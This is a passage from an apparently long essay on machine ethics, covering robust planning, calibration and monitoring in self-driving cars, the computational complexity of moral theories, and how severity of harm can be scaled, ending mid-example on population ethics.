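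He accepts that these trade-offs are common but not inevitable, and their severity varies widely. They are severe in lending and medicine, where the missing facts are often private, but mild when the missing fact is whether someone is under a car, since a sensor that detects a body there would threaten nobody's privacy. The robotaxi's left camera already had the woman's legs in view, so Cruise's problem was less which inputs it selected than how the software used them.

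### Modelling what people judge right

When a system learns ethics from people, its model of their judgements depends on statistical assumptions as well as their answers. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) rebuilt a published model of moral decisions in driving and changed its assumptions one at a time to test how much they matter.

The data came from a German experiment that 201 people completed. They drove a virtual car at 36 mph and had to choose which of two lanes to steer into when both contained obstacles, such as a boy, an old man or a group of people. The model gives each driver a set of weights for features including youth, old age and self-preservation. It adds up the weights of everything in each lane, and the larger the difference between the totals, the higher the probability it assigns to one choice over the other.

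Each person made only a couple of dozen choices, too few to determine their weights. The model therefore starts from a prior, an assumption about how people's weights are distributed before their answers are taken into account. The original model used a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which hardly anyone is far from the group's average. Sivill questioned whether moral opinion is so tightly clustered and tried priors that allow for more people far from the average.

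As a simplified example, suppose the group's average weight for sparing children is 0 and one woman's answers indicate a weight of 6. If the prior and her answers each have a spread of 1, a normal prior puts her most probable weight at 3, halfway to the average. With the prior Sivill used, Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the same answers put it at 5. The normal prior halves the weight her answers indicate because it treats people with such strong preferences as very rare.

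Under the original assumptions, the model correctly predicted 82 per cent of choices outside its training data. Loosening the assumption about how much people differ improved the predictions. The best result, 85.5 per cent, came from a prior that included each person's stated principles, such as how strongly they agreed that protecting oneself should come before protecting others. But accuracy with this prior varied widely between portions of the data, and Sivill infers that some people act on their principles much more than others.

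Sivill then applied the model to 20 more varied dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, and had to choose how many moral features to use to describe them. Accuracy rose as the number of features increased to seven, then fell. With eleven, the calculation no longer converged on an answer. A model with too few features leaves out considerations that people care about, while one with too many has too little data for each. Sivill declines to conclude that seven features are enough to capture anyone's morality.

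A gain of 3.5 percentage points is modest, and the drivers were Western volunteers choosing among male figures in a simulation. Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure. An assumption that pulls every estimate towards the average most distorts the estimates for people with unusual convictions, who are too few to affect the overall score much. A hospital that used a model with this assumption to infer what an unconscious patient would have wanted could be right about most patients but systematically wrong about members of a small religious community.

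### Planning for the worst plausible model

If designers cannot make a model accurate enough, they can plan for its being wrong. In robust planning, the designer replaces the single model with a set of plausible ones, M, and the system picks the action whose expected harm is lowest under the least favourable of them:

choose the action a that minimises the maximum, over all models m in M, of the expected harm of a under m.

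Caution about the model can favour acting over waiting, as the Lost Insulin case shows. Waiting is better than stealing only if the chance of dying in each hour is below about 0.29. Suppose Hal's best estimate is 0.2, which gives waiting an expected harm of 3.6, but he cannot rule out 0.6, which gives 8.4. Stealing has an expected harm of 5, so his best estimate favours waiting. A robust planner uses the 8.4 instead, and so selects the plan in which Hal enters Carla's house and steals the insulin.

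In a hypothetical case, a car drives past 40 parked vans, each of which might hide a child about to run out. Hitting a child counts as a harm of 1,000, and stopping to check behind a van counts as 1. The best estimate of the danger is one in 20,000 for each van, but the designers cannot rule out one in 500. The car could also slow down, which counts as 0.1 and reduces the danger by 90%.

| Action at each van | Expected harm, best estimate | Expected harm, worst plausible model | Total for 40 vans, best estimate |
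|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Slow down | 0.105 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Stop and check | 1 | 1 | 40 |

If the car can only drive on or stop, worst-case planning makes it stop at every van. It accepts 40 units of delay to avoid an expected harm of 2, and nobody would use it. If the car can also slow down, the same rule picks that option, and the loss is only 2.2 units more than from driving on. A robust planner is much less cautious when it has moderate options, or when the designers have the evidence to shrink the set of probabilities it considers. If they could rule out any danger above one in 10,000, the worst-case expected harm from driving on would be 0.1, and the car would have no reason even to slow down.

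The rule gives little guidance when stopping is dangerous too. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) reports that Cruise recalled software in 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, increasing the risk of a crash. If the plausible models include a cyclist close behind the car as well as a child behind the van, every action has a terrible worst case. The decision then depends on which remote dangers the designers happened to include.

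A related technique places a "shield" between the planner and the controls to block actions that could lead to a forbidden outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to systems whose observations arrive late, and tests shielded cars in driving simulators. Suppose a car's picture of a pedestrian is 0.2 seconds old. At 1.5 metres a second, she may have moved up to 30 centimetres in any direction, and the shield has to allow for every place she could be. If the delay is half a second, that distance grows to 75 centimetres and the shield has to block more actions. Allowing for the delay helps prevent collisions that an ordinary shield could fail to block, but it will sometimes hold the car back for a pedestrian who has not moved.

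### Calibrated uncertainty and monitoring

The c/H rule needs a probability, and a system's stated probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, so that events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Designers can check this against past cases and adjust the numbers. This takes a lot of data, especially for grave harms. A tester needs about 10,000 cases to see even ten events that have a probability of 0.1 per cent.

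Good calibration overall can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose a car assigns a 0.1 per cent chance of injury to each of 100,000 manoeuvres, and 100 injuries follow. Its calibration looks perfect. But if 1,000 of those manoeuvres came straight after a collision and caused 50 of the injuries, the true risk in those cases was 5 per cent, fifty times the stated figure. In the other cases it was about half the stated figure, so the errors cancel out on average. Testers can find the problem by checking post-collision manoeuvres separately, if they think to do so and have enough cases.

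Monitoring is meant to catch the cases nobody thought of. A monitor compares the current situation with those engineers used to train or test the system, and raises an alarm if the situation looks unfamiliar. The system can then stop or ask a person for help. The main drawback is false alarms. If one trip in 10,000 involves an unfamiliar situation, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary trips, only about one alarm in 106 will be real. If every alarm does 1 unit of harm and the accident it is meant to prevent does 1,000, the monitor is worth having only if an unfamiliar situation would otherwise lead to that accident more than about 10.6 per cent of the time. A graver harm justifies more false alarms, just as it justifies a lower threshold for stopping.

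A monitor can respond to a problem without identifying its cause. The robotaxi's software never identified that a woman was under the car, but as she impeded its movement, its left rear wheel turned differently from the others. The car treated this as a fault and stopped. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor triggered about four seconds after the car began to pull over, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

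## How much computation does an ethical decision need?

A system with a perfectly accurate world model still has to work out which of its options is best, and it may have more options than any computer could examine. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. You could make a decent salad by looking at each ingredient once and taking the ones you like, but some of them, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, might taste bad together. To be sure of making the best salad, you would have to compare every possible combination of ingredients.

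Each ingredient is either in the bowl or not, so n ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads, leaving out the empty bowl. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one a second. Each new ingredient doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (The paper gives 37 billion years, which is the time at one salad a second.)

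Medical decisions can have the same structure. Suppose a doctor has ten possible measures for a patient, and any of them may interact with the others. A computer can easily compare the 1,023 possible sets of measures. If the order also matters, as when a sedative has a different effect before a scan than after it, there are 9,864,100 sequences. With 20 measures there are about 6.6 billion billion sequences, and a computer that assessed a billion a second would need about 210 years to assess them all.

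### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists measure time by counting a program's steps, because the number of seconds depends on the speed of the machine. They call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle within such a limit.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", even if finding that evidence is slow. One example is "Is there a salad that scores at least 9 out of 10?" You can check a proposed salad with a single taste, but finding one that scores high enough may require trying them all. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every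 problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest problems are probably harder than any in NP. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Undecidable problems, such as the halting problem, are harder still, because no algorithm answers every case correctly.

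### Where the difficulty comes from in each moral theory

Stenseke treats a consequentialist machine as one that predicts, a deontological machine as one that follows rules, and a virtuous machine as one that learns. He then considers how hard each task is. The table gives his main results.

| Theory | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Pick the best single action when the outcomes are known | Steps grow in proportion to the number of actions |
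| Consequentialism | Pick the best set of actions when they interact | Steps double with each extra action |
| Consequentialism | Work out how probable an outcome is from its causes | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Consequentialism | Plan with an incomplete view of the situation | PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps, undecidable for an unlimited future |
| Deontology | Look up a stored rule for a recognised situation | The same few steps every time |
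| Deontology | Find stable strategies that serve everyone best | NP-hard |
| Deontology | Check whether a statement about necessity and possibility always holds | PSPACE-complete in several standard logics |
| Virtue ethics | Learn good behaviour from examples | The number of examples needed depends on the data, which can be arbitrarily bad |

A consequentialist who knows the outcomes can easily pick the best single action, but comparing sets of interacting actions is hard, and so is predicting an action's outcomes. Programs often make predictions with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Stenseke's example uses eight yes-or-no facts to link staffing at a railway station to a runaway trolley. Eight such facts have only 256 combinations, but 50 have more than a million billion.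 A program can make predictions quickly if the facts form a simple chain, with each depending only on the one before, but no known method is fast for every network.

A robot that cannot see everything has to plan for each thing it might observe on the way, which multiplies the possibilities again. With three possible observations at each step, there are 59,049 sequences after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty.

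Other people make prediction even harder because they are predicting too. A car at a junction may have to predict what another driver will do, which depends on what she thinks the car will do. If the planner considers N versions of the other driver at each of l levels of prediction, it has to solve on the order of Nˡ planning problems. Four versions and four levels make 256 problems, each PSPACE-complete by itself. People seem to reason through far fewer levels. Stenseke cites an analysis of many experimental games, which found that players reasoned 1.5 levels deep on average.

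More computation can make selfish agents behave worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other in every one. Betrayal in the last round can't be punished later, so both players betray then. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The economist Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation can survive if the players' memories are too small to count to the last round.

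The deontologist's simplest task is to follow a rule of the form "if X, do Y". This seems to need almost no computation, because the program only has to recognise X. Stenseke points out that it works only if the program recognises X correctly and Y is right every time X occurs. Somebody has to gather the knowledge needed to ensure both beforehand.

A program that applies the Golden Rule by checking 10 actions against 20 preferences of each of 50 people makes 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. The harder part is the world model, which must include what those 50 people want and how each action would affect them.

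Society can also reduce the computation a decision needs by changing the situation. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment could each try to work out what the other will do, or they could obey a traffic light. With the light, neither driver gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys. Algorithms can find such arrangements in polynomial time, but finding the one that is best for everyone is NP-hard in nearly every kind of large game that researchers have studied.

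### Finding a plan and judging one

A machine may have to judge a plan that someone else proposes, which can be a different problem from finding one. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) defines the condition an action must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, then analyses how long it takes to meet each condition. Hedonism was the least complex. Consequentialism and deontology belonged to equivalent complexity classes, which should surprise anyone who expects following duties to take less computation than calculating consequences. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius) reports that both take exponential time in the worst case.

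Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020) reached a different result for whole plans. According to Stenseke, they found that a program can judge a plan by two versions of deontology in linear time, so a plan with twice as many steps takes about twice as long. If the duties concern the actions themselves, the program can go through the plan and check that no step is forbidden.

Judging the same plan by utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. A utilitarian has to know whether some other plan would have done more good, so judging one plan can be as hard as planning from scratch.

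Checking a plan against principles based on avoiding harm was co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the counterpart of NP and contains problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer. A computer may be able to confirm quickly that a particular combination of steps causes harm, but approving a 20-step plan could require ruling out about a million combinations.

Stenseke and Balkenius describe the findings on deontology as conflicting. The findings most likely differ because the two studies mean different things by "deontology". A program can apply a ban on lying by checking each step, but applying a duty to act only on principles that everyone could adopt requires much more computation.

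Because of the linear result, a designer can have one program propose plans by any method and another check them against a list of forbidden actions before the deadline. Finding the best plan that avoids those actions may still take too long.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. A perfect machine would have to find the best answer to every problem its moral theory poses, but for most such problems, no efficient method can guarantee one. His Moral Tractability Thesis extends this idea to people. If human moral thinking must also work within realistic resources, there is a limit to the problems we can reasonably expect a follower of any moral theory to solve.

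The conclusion follows if "perfect" means optimal in every case. But the results, like the undecidability arguments, rule out only a guarantee, and provide little evidence about whether a machine can be reliable enough.

They are also results about the worst case, which may not arise in practice. In kidney exchange, for example, surgeons can swap donors among patients whose own relatives are incompatible, usually in rings of only two or three patient-donor pairs. Choosing the best set of rings is NP-hard when rings of three are allowed, but exchange programmes routinely find it because the cases that arise in hospitals are much easier than the worst ones.

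Stenseke accepts much of this. He notes that small problems pose no difficulty, whatever their complexity class, that the running time of many NP-hard problems grows quickly with only one part of the input, and that a running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as tractable but is useless in practice. Stenseke and Balkenius add that a self-driving car with specialised sensors and enough training might need very little time to choose between collisions.

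Engineers can test this for a given domain by running a planner on thousands of recorded cases under the real deadline and counting how often it finishes. They should break down the results by severity, because the argument from typical cases is weakest where the hard cases are also the most serious. A motorway pile-up involves more vehicles than an ordinary lane change, with less certainty about each and less time to decide. If a planner finishes in time in 99.9 per cent of cases, the remaining 0.1 per cent may include most of the crashes.

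### When an approximate answer is enough

A machine that can't find the best answer may still find one that is nearly as good. Many moral philosophers would say that this is all morality requires, because an action can be permissible without being the best available. Stenseke replies that the designer then has to say how far from the best is acceptable, and that the answer may vary greatly from case to case.

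For some problems, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a fixed margin of the best one. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. The babysitters learn what a child is doing only by attending to that child, and meanwhile the others may get into mischief. A hospital ward with too few nurses faces the same problem with higher stakes. The general problem is called the restless bandit, and it is PSPACE-hard even to determine whether the best possible score is above zero. Any method that always came within, say, 10 per cent of the best score could be used to determine this, so an efficient one almost certainly doesn't exist. This result also concerns the worst case, and an actual ward may have patterns that make the problem much easier.

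One algorithm for Bayesian networks produces approximate answers in polynomial time as long as the network contains no extreme probabilities, such as values close to zero. In a critical domain, those may be the values that matter most, because grave accidents are usually rare.

### The outcome that sampling misses

Planners often avoid examining every possible future by simulating a random sample and averaging the results. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.001 of killing someone, and the planner simulates 100 futures. The probability that none of them contains the death is

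(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 0.905.

The planner therefore misses the death about 90 per cent of the time. It would miss an outcome with a thousand deaths just as often, because severity doesn't affect this calculation.

If the death counts as 1,000 units of harm, the true expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. In about 90 per cent of runs the planner's estimate is 0. In about 9 per cent its samples include one death, and the estimate is 1,000 / 100 = 10. Averaged over many runs the estimate is correct, but in any single run it is either zero or at least ten times the true value. If the alternative action is certain to cause 0.5 units of harm, the planner should choose it, but in about 90 per cent of runs it won't.

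If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a death, a planner would need to simulate about 3,000 futures to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that death at least once. At a millisecond each, that takes three seconds, which is acceptable for a lender but far too slow for a car about to crash. A planner that ignores the risk can appear to perform well, because the death will usually not happen.

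A better method is to sample severe outcomes more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose the planner simulates the death with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. It then multiplies the harm in each of those futures by 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, so each death counts as 10 units instead of 1,000. In 100 futures it will see about ten deaths, and the estimate will be about

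(10 × 10) / 100 = 1,

which is correct. The chance of seeing no deaths falls from 90 per cent to about one in 38,000. The typical error in the estimate falls from about 3.2 to 0.3, with the same number of simulations.

The estimate is right on average if the model is right and every harmful outcome has some chance of being sampled. But the designers can make the simulator produce severe outcomes more often only if they know which outcomes are severe and what leads to them. The correction also depends on their knowing the true probability of an outcome. If they believe it is 0.001 when it is really 0.01, the planner's estimate of the harm will look precise but be ten times too low. No sampling method can find an accident that the simulator cannot represent, such as a pedestrian trapped under a car in a simulator where people vanish after an impact.

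### Answers before the deadline

An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer quickly and improves it until time runs out. A simple version plans one step ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the latest result. Better versions also calculate how much the plan could still improve. If the best plan so far has an expected harm of 12, and the program has shown that no plan can have an expected harm below 9, then continuing the search could reduce expected harm by at most 3 units.

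An anytime planner always has an answer, but its early answers can be wrong. In the example of the platform that sanctioned its users, a planner that had to stop after two steps would have sanctioned the connector, because its forecast would not yet have included the backlash.

The system must also determine when to stop computing. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels two metres in every tenth of a second it spends computing, so a slightly better plan may arrive too late to use. A stationary car can take longer to decide. The Cruise robotaxi began to pull over 0.05 seconds after it stopped, although waiting a few more seconds would have done little harm to the traffic.

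Heuristic search saves time by examining promising options first and discarding those that cannot be the best. Suppose the doctor's program has found a complete plan with an expected harm of 4 units, and one of the ten measures would do 5 units of harm if it came first. If later steps can only add harm, every sequence that begins with that measure is worse than the plan already found. The program can discard all 986,410 of these sequences without examining them and still find the best plan.

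More generally, a program can use estimates of the harm still to come and keep that guarantee, as long as the estimates are never too high. If an estimate is too high, the program may discard the best plan. But when the estimates are low enough to be safe, it often discards very few plans. Kolker and colleagues' planner also used estimates, and it still examined most of the combinations in the Lost Insulin case. This didn't matter because the problem was small, but it might matter in an intensive care unit.

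### Deciding in advance

If a system has no time to compute a plan when it must act, its designers can solve the planning problem beforehand in the laboratory and store the best action for each state. The system can then look up the best action, according to its model, almost immediately.

The difficulty is the number of states. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, the table needs 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, which would fit on a phone at one byte each. With 50 facts, the table would take up more than a million gigabytes. A much smaller neural network can replace it, but there is usually no guarantee that the network's answer in a particular state is the best one.

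Stenseke and Balkenius tested the usefulness of stored decisions by running three programs in a simulation with ten situations. Each situation offered several actions with values from −40 to +40, which the programs didn't know at the start. The first program tried every action, then compared all the values each time before choosing the best. The second settled for any action with a positive value. The third explored like the first, but once it found the best action for a situation, it saved a rule to take that action whenever the situation came up again.

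Stenseke and Balkenius ran each program for 300 rounds of decisions, and each program's average result began to settle after about 100. The second program was much faster than the first but produced satisfactory results instead of the best ones. The third did as well as the first with a twentieth of the computation. Stenseke and Balkenius take this as evidence that deontological rules can reduce the computation needed to calculate consequences. Rule utilitarians have long recommended using rules in roughly this way.

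The saving is real, but it comes partly from the simulation's design. The values never changed, so the first program kept repeating a comparison when it could have stored the result. In a hospital, new drugs arrive and bacteria become resistant, so a stored rule can go out of date, and a program that no longer makes the comparison will not detect this.

The programs also discovered bad actions by taking them. This does no harm in a simulation, but Stenseke and Balkenius say that full exploration is suitable only where no action has a devastating consequence. In a critical domain, a program has to explore in a simulator or in records of past cases, which again raises the question of whether the model is accurate.

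### Simple rules as a fallback

When a planner runs out of time, a few simple rules can still restrict what the system does. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, distinguishes rules about which actions to take from constraints on what must never happen. If a program can ensure that it satisfies a constraint, it is mathematically certain never to enter the forbidden state, as the program represents that state. Constraints are therefore most useful when a violation would be extremely harmful.

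Only simple rules take little computation to apply. An early attempt to build an ethical governor from formal logic had problems with speed, which faster computers may fix. It also had trouble with simple contradictions between rules and situations, which made it hard to give guarantees. Some principles can't be reduced to a quick check. Nallur argues that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that its military purpose justifies the harm it causes.

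The designer also has to choose the rules before knowing what will happen. This is a particular weakness in a fallback, because an unusual situation may be the reason the planner is running out of time. A rule that is right 99 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic might be right much less often in the cases where the car uses it, so engineers need to test it on those cases.

Some designs combine rules with a short forecast. Nallur describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. These laws put preventing harm to people first, obeying orders second and protecting the robot third. Every few seconds, a separate part of the software predicted the result of the robot's current plan. If that result would break a law, the software interrupted the plan and gave the robot a new goal. Harm to a person carried the largest penalty.

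The robot didn't have to find the best possible plan, so it could repeat the check as it moved. But its decisions depended on a few numbers, and Nallur warns that a typing error in them could completely reverse the robot's priorities while the program still ran. He sees no way to find such mistakes except through expensive, careful experiments.

### Does more reasoning help language models?

Developers can vary how much computation a language model uses by changing how much it writes before it answers. In Levine and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that had models simulate a negotiation produced the most text and nearly perfect scores on the hard cases.

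That is some evidence that more reasoning helps, but the prompts changed the kind of reasoning as well as the amount, and the negotiation prompt included the marking standard. A model given the same standard and told to answer in one sentence might have done nearly as well. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and vary only the length of the reasoning. People who had seen neither the prompt nor the reasoning would then need to judge the decisions.

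The benefit of further reasoning should also depend on why the short answer is wrong. More reasoning can help a model that has overlooked a patient's allergy in her notes. If nobody recorded the allergy, the model could still prescribe a drug she is allergic to, however long it reasons.

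## Can severity be put on a scale?

An ambulance service has one free crew and two calls. If the crew doesn't go to the first, one person will die. If it doesn't go to the second, ten passengers in an overturned coach will each suffer a serious injury. Suppose the dispatch software can predict these outcomes with certainty and has plenty of time to compute. The only task left is to compare one death with ten serious injuries, and a better world model or a faster processor would not help with that.

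Designers have represented severity in at least five ways: as a number, as the degree to which an action satisfies or violates a duty, as a ranking, as hard limits with ordinary weighing below them, and as words that leave the comparison to judgement. These methods do not all lead to the same decision about where to send the ambulance.

### A single number

Kolker and colleagues criticise scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100. With those scores, the ten injured passengers count the same as the dying person, and an eleventh would send the crew to the coach. Kolker and colleagues may object because ten injuries seem too few to equal a death, in which case scoring a death at −10,000 would raise the number to a thousand. But if they think no number of injuries is as bad as a death, they will reject any score.

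Governments routinely assign such scores. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) explains how the American regulator of trucks and buses values the crashes that a new rule might prevent. The regulator grades injuries by severity and counts each level as a fraction of a death. It values a death using the "value of a statistical life", which the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

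| Injury | Fraction of a death | Value | Injuries needed to outweigh one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 334 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 22 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 10 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 4 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 2 |
| Fatal | 1 | $14,200,000 | – |

The official weights for a serious injury and a death have almost the same ratio as the −10 and −100 that were meant to look absurd. Ten serious injuries count as 1.05 deaths, so software using this table would send the ambulance to the coach.

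The $14.2 million reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

The fractions, by contrast, come from studies that rated types of injury by severity and duration in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. DOT relies on these studies because, as it concedes in guidance from 2011, research cannot produce a credible value for every possible injury. If an injury makes each of a person's 40 remaining years 10.5 per cent worse, she loses the equivalent of 4.2 years, and the injury counts as 0.105 of a death.

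Putting severity on one scale makes decisions consistent and lets people criticize the weights. But FMCSA uses its weights to judge rules before anyone knows who will be hurt, and a weight that seems reasonable for that purpose may seem monstrous to the family of the person at the first address. The inputs are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. They come from police reports, which sort injuries into broad classes such as "incapacitating", and a statistical table then converts these classes into finer medical levels.

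A stored number can also go out of date. The value of a statistical life was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. Software that still used the 2012 figure alongside 2025 prices for delay would undervalue a life by more than a third. The scale also covers only harm, so it has no entry for breaking a promise or overriding a patient's refusal.

### Graded duties

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson designed GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from cases, to handle duties as well as harms. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit explain in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* that GenEth represents these with integers. Experts list the ethically relevant features of a domain, then score each action on each feature, usually from −2 for a strong violation to 2 for strong satisfaction.

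In their example, a machine must choose between two ways of treating a patient. Action A scores 1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting her autonomy. Action B scores −1 and 2. A is 2 levels better on preventing harm and 3 levels worse on autonomy. GenEth searches for the most general principle that fits the experts' verdicts on its training cases. It might learn that a 2-level gain in preventing harm justifies losing at most 2 levels of autonomy. B would then be right, because choosing A loses 3.

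With this method, experts do not have to decide how much autonomy is worth relative to other goods. A doctor who could not say how many broken legs are as bad as a forced injection may easily call the injection a strong violation. But with only five levels, if a death scores −2 and a serious injury −1, a bruise has to score either the same as the serious injury or nothing at all. More levels would help only if experts could tell them apart reliably. The experts' verdicts must also be consistent, because the learning technique cannot use contradictory cases until someone removes the contradictions.

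### Lexical priority

Under lexical priority, deaths always come ahead of injuries, so the crew goes to the dying person no matter how many coaches have overturned. Kolker and colleagues mention a planner by Stojanovski and colleagues that has this structure. It first avoids harm and only then tries to do as much good as possible.

The ranking reflects the conviction that preventing bruises, however many, could not justify a death, and a designer can specify it without deciding how many lesser harms equal one death. It is less convincing near the boundary between two categories. Because permanent unconsciousness is not classed as death, the software would prevent one death rather than a thousand cases of permanent unconsciousness. Moving such cases into the higher category creates the same problem at the new boundary.

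In a small enough domain, a single numerical scale can represent lexical priority, the rule that avoiding deaths always comes before avoiding injuries. If no incident can injure more than 50 people, scoring each injury at −1 and each death at −51 always gives the same answer as this rule. The rule is harder to accept when deaths are possible rather than certain, because almost every action carries some chance of one.

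### Hard limits with weighing below them

Dispatchers could instead forbid the software to leave any life-threatening call unanswered for more than 15 minutes, and let it weigh everything else numerically. If a second crew will be free in ten minutes and the dying person can wait that long, the first crew can go to the coach. Lexical priority would allow this only if the wait did not increase the risk of death. The limit gives the software more freedom, but still prevents the person at the first address from being left waiting indefinitely because more people need help elsewhere.

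However, the limit forbids a 16-minute wait whatever the benefit, while treating a 14-minute wait as just one more harm to weigh. It also treats all violations alike. If two people are dying and only one crew is free, every choice breaks the limit, and the software needs another rule to choose between a 16-minute wait and a 60-minute one. Eckersley suggests in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that designers might weight each constraint and measure how far an action violates it. That would settle the choice, but designers would again have to assign numbers to waits above the limit.

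### Words left to judgement

Developers of general-purpose language models cannot list the situations their models will encounter, and they mostly describe severity in words. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists factors for the model to consider, including how severe, reversible and probable a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented, but gives no figures. It also names acts Claude must never perform, whatever the argument for them, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, helping to attack power grids or water systems, and producing sexual material involving children.

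The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar structure. It sets red lines against the gravest harms, including torture, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and child abuse. It also says that a model acting for a user should take care over side effects, especially those that are hard to undo. Both documents set hard limits on some harms and describe in words, not numbers, how to weigh the rest. A language model can always respect the limits by declining a request, because they restrict what it does, not what happens in the world. Dispatch software can't avoid harm by declining, because if it doesn't send the crew, both calls go unanswered.

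Reversibility is a useful addition to severity. Deleting a company's only copy of its payroll records and deleting one of two copies may cause the same trouble at first, but people can correct the second mistake. Words can also cover harms that nobody thought to put in a table, but two careful readers may disagree about what counts as severe. Neither document says whether ten serious injuries are worse than a death. Developers have to test a model to find out how it makes that comparison, and it may answer differently when they change the wording.

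### Can many small harms outweigh a grave one?

The choice among these representations depends partly on an old dispute about aggregation, the adding up of harms to different people. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that enough headaches are worse than a death. Most people agree that some number of paralysing injuries would be worse than one death, and that some larger number of lost legs would be worse than those injuries. The same step can be repeated from lost legs to broken legs, then to bouts of flu, then to headaches. If it takes 100 of each lesser harm to outweigh one of the next greater harm, then after five steps it takes 100⁵, or 10 billion, headaches to outweigh one death.

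Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross adds that societies already accept such trades. A lower speed limit would save lives, but people tolerate a higher one because it saves many drivers a little time. This example is weaker than the chain, since nobody knows in advance who will die because of the higher limit, and most of those at risk also benefit from it.

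Frances Kamm uses a hypothetical case to argue against simply adding up benefits. You can save either Alice's life or Bob's, and if you save Bob you can also cure Carol's sore throat. Anyone who adds up benefits must save Bob, but Kamm holds that Alice and Bob should have an equal chance. A sore throat is irrelevant when lives are at stake, she argues, and it would wrong Alice to deny her a chance to live for the sake of one. If saving Bob also saved Carol's leg, that might be a good enough reason to choose him.

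Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a rule in 2014. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and the claims that count are weighted by strength and added up. To test whether a smaller harm is relevant to a death, he asks whether a person could permissibly spare herself that harm instead of saving a stranger's life. She may do so to keep a hand but not to avoid a headache, so only the loss of the hand is relevant.

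Voorhoeve's rule can make the choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose the crew can prevent one death, 1,000 lost hands or a million broken fingers. A lost hand is relevant to a death, and a broken finger is relevant to a lost hand but not to a death. While all three calls are open, the broken fingers don't count and the lost hands outweigh the death, so the crew sets out to prevent the lost hands. If the call about the dying person is then cancelled, the broken fingers count and outweigh the lost hands. The crew should then switch to preventing the broken fingers, although the injuries at stake in the two remaining calls are the same as before.

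Voorhoeve accepts this consequence, but a system that gives each option a fixed score can't reproduce it, because an option's score doesn't change when someone cancels another call. Using the official injury weights therefore means siding with Norcross, since they allow 334 minor injuries to outweigh a death. A designer who agreed with Voorhoeve would have to ignore minor injuries whenever a life was at stake, but could still let enough serious injuries outweigh a death.

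### The argument against a single objective

Eckersley concludes from a related problem that systems making high-stakes decisions should not maximise a single objective function, a measure that ranks every possible outcome. In population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people, several proofs show that no complete ranking can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. He presents a simple one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which the invented numbers below illustrate.

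Compare four populations:

- A: 1,000 people with excellent lives, at welfare level 100
- B: the same 1,000 at level 101, plus a million people at level 1
- C: 1,001,000 people, all at level 2
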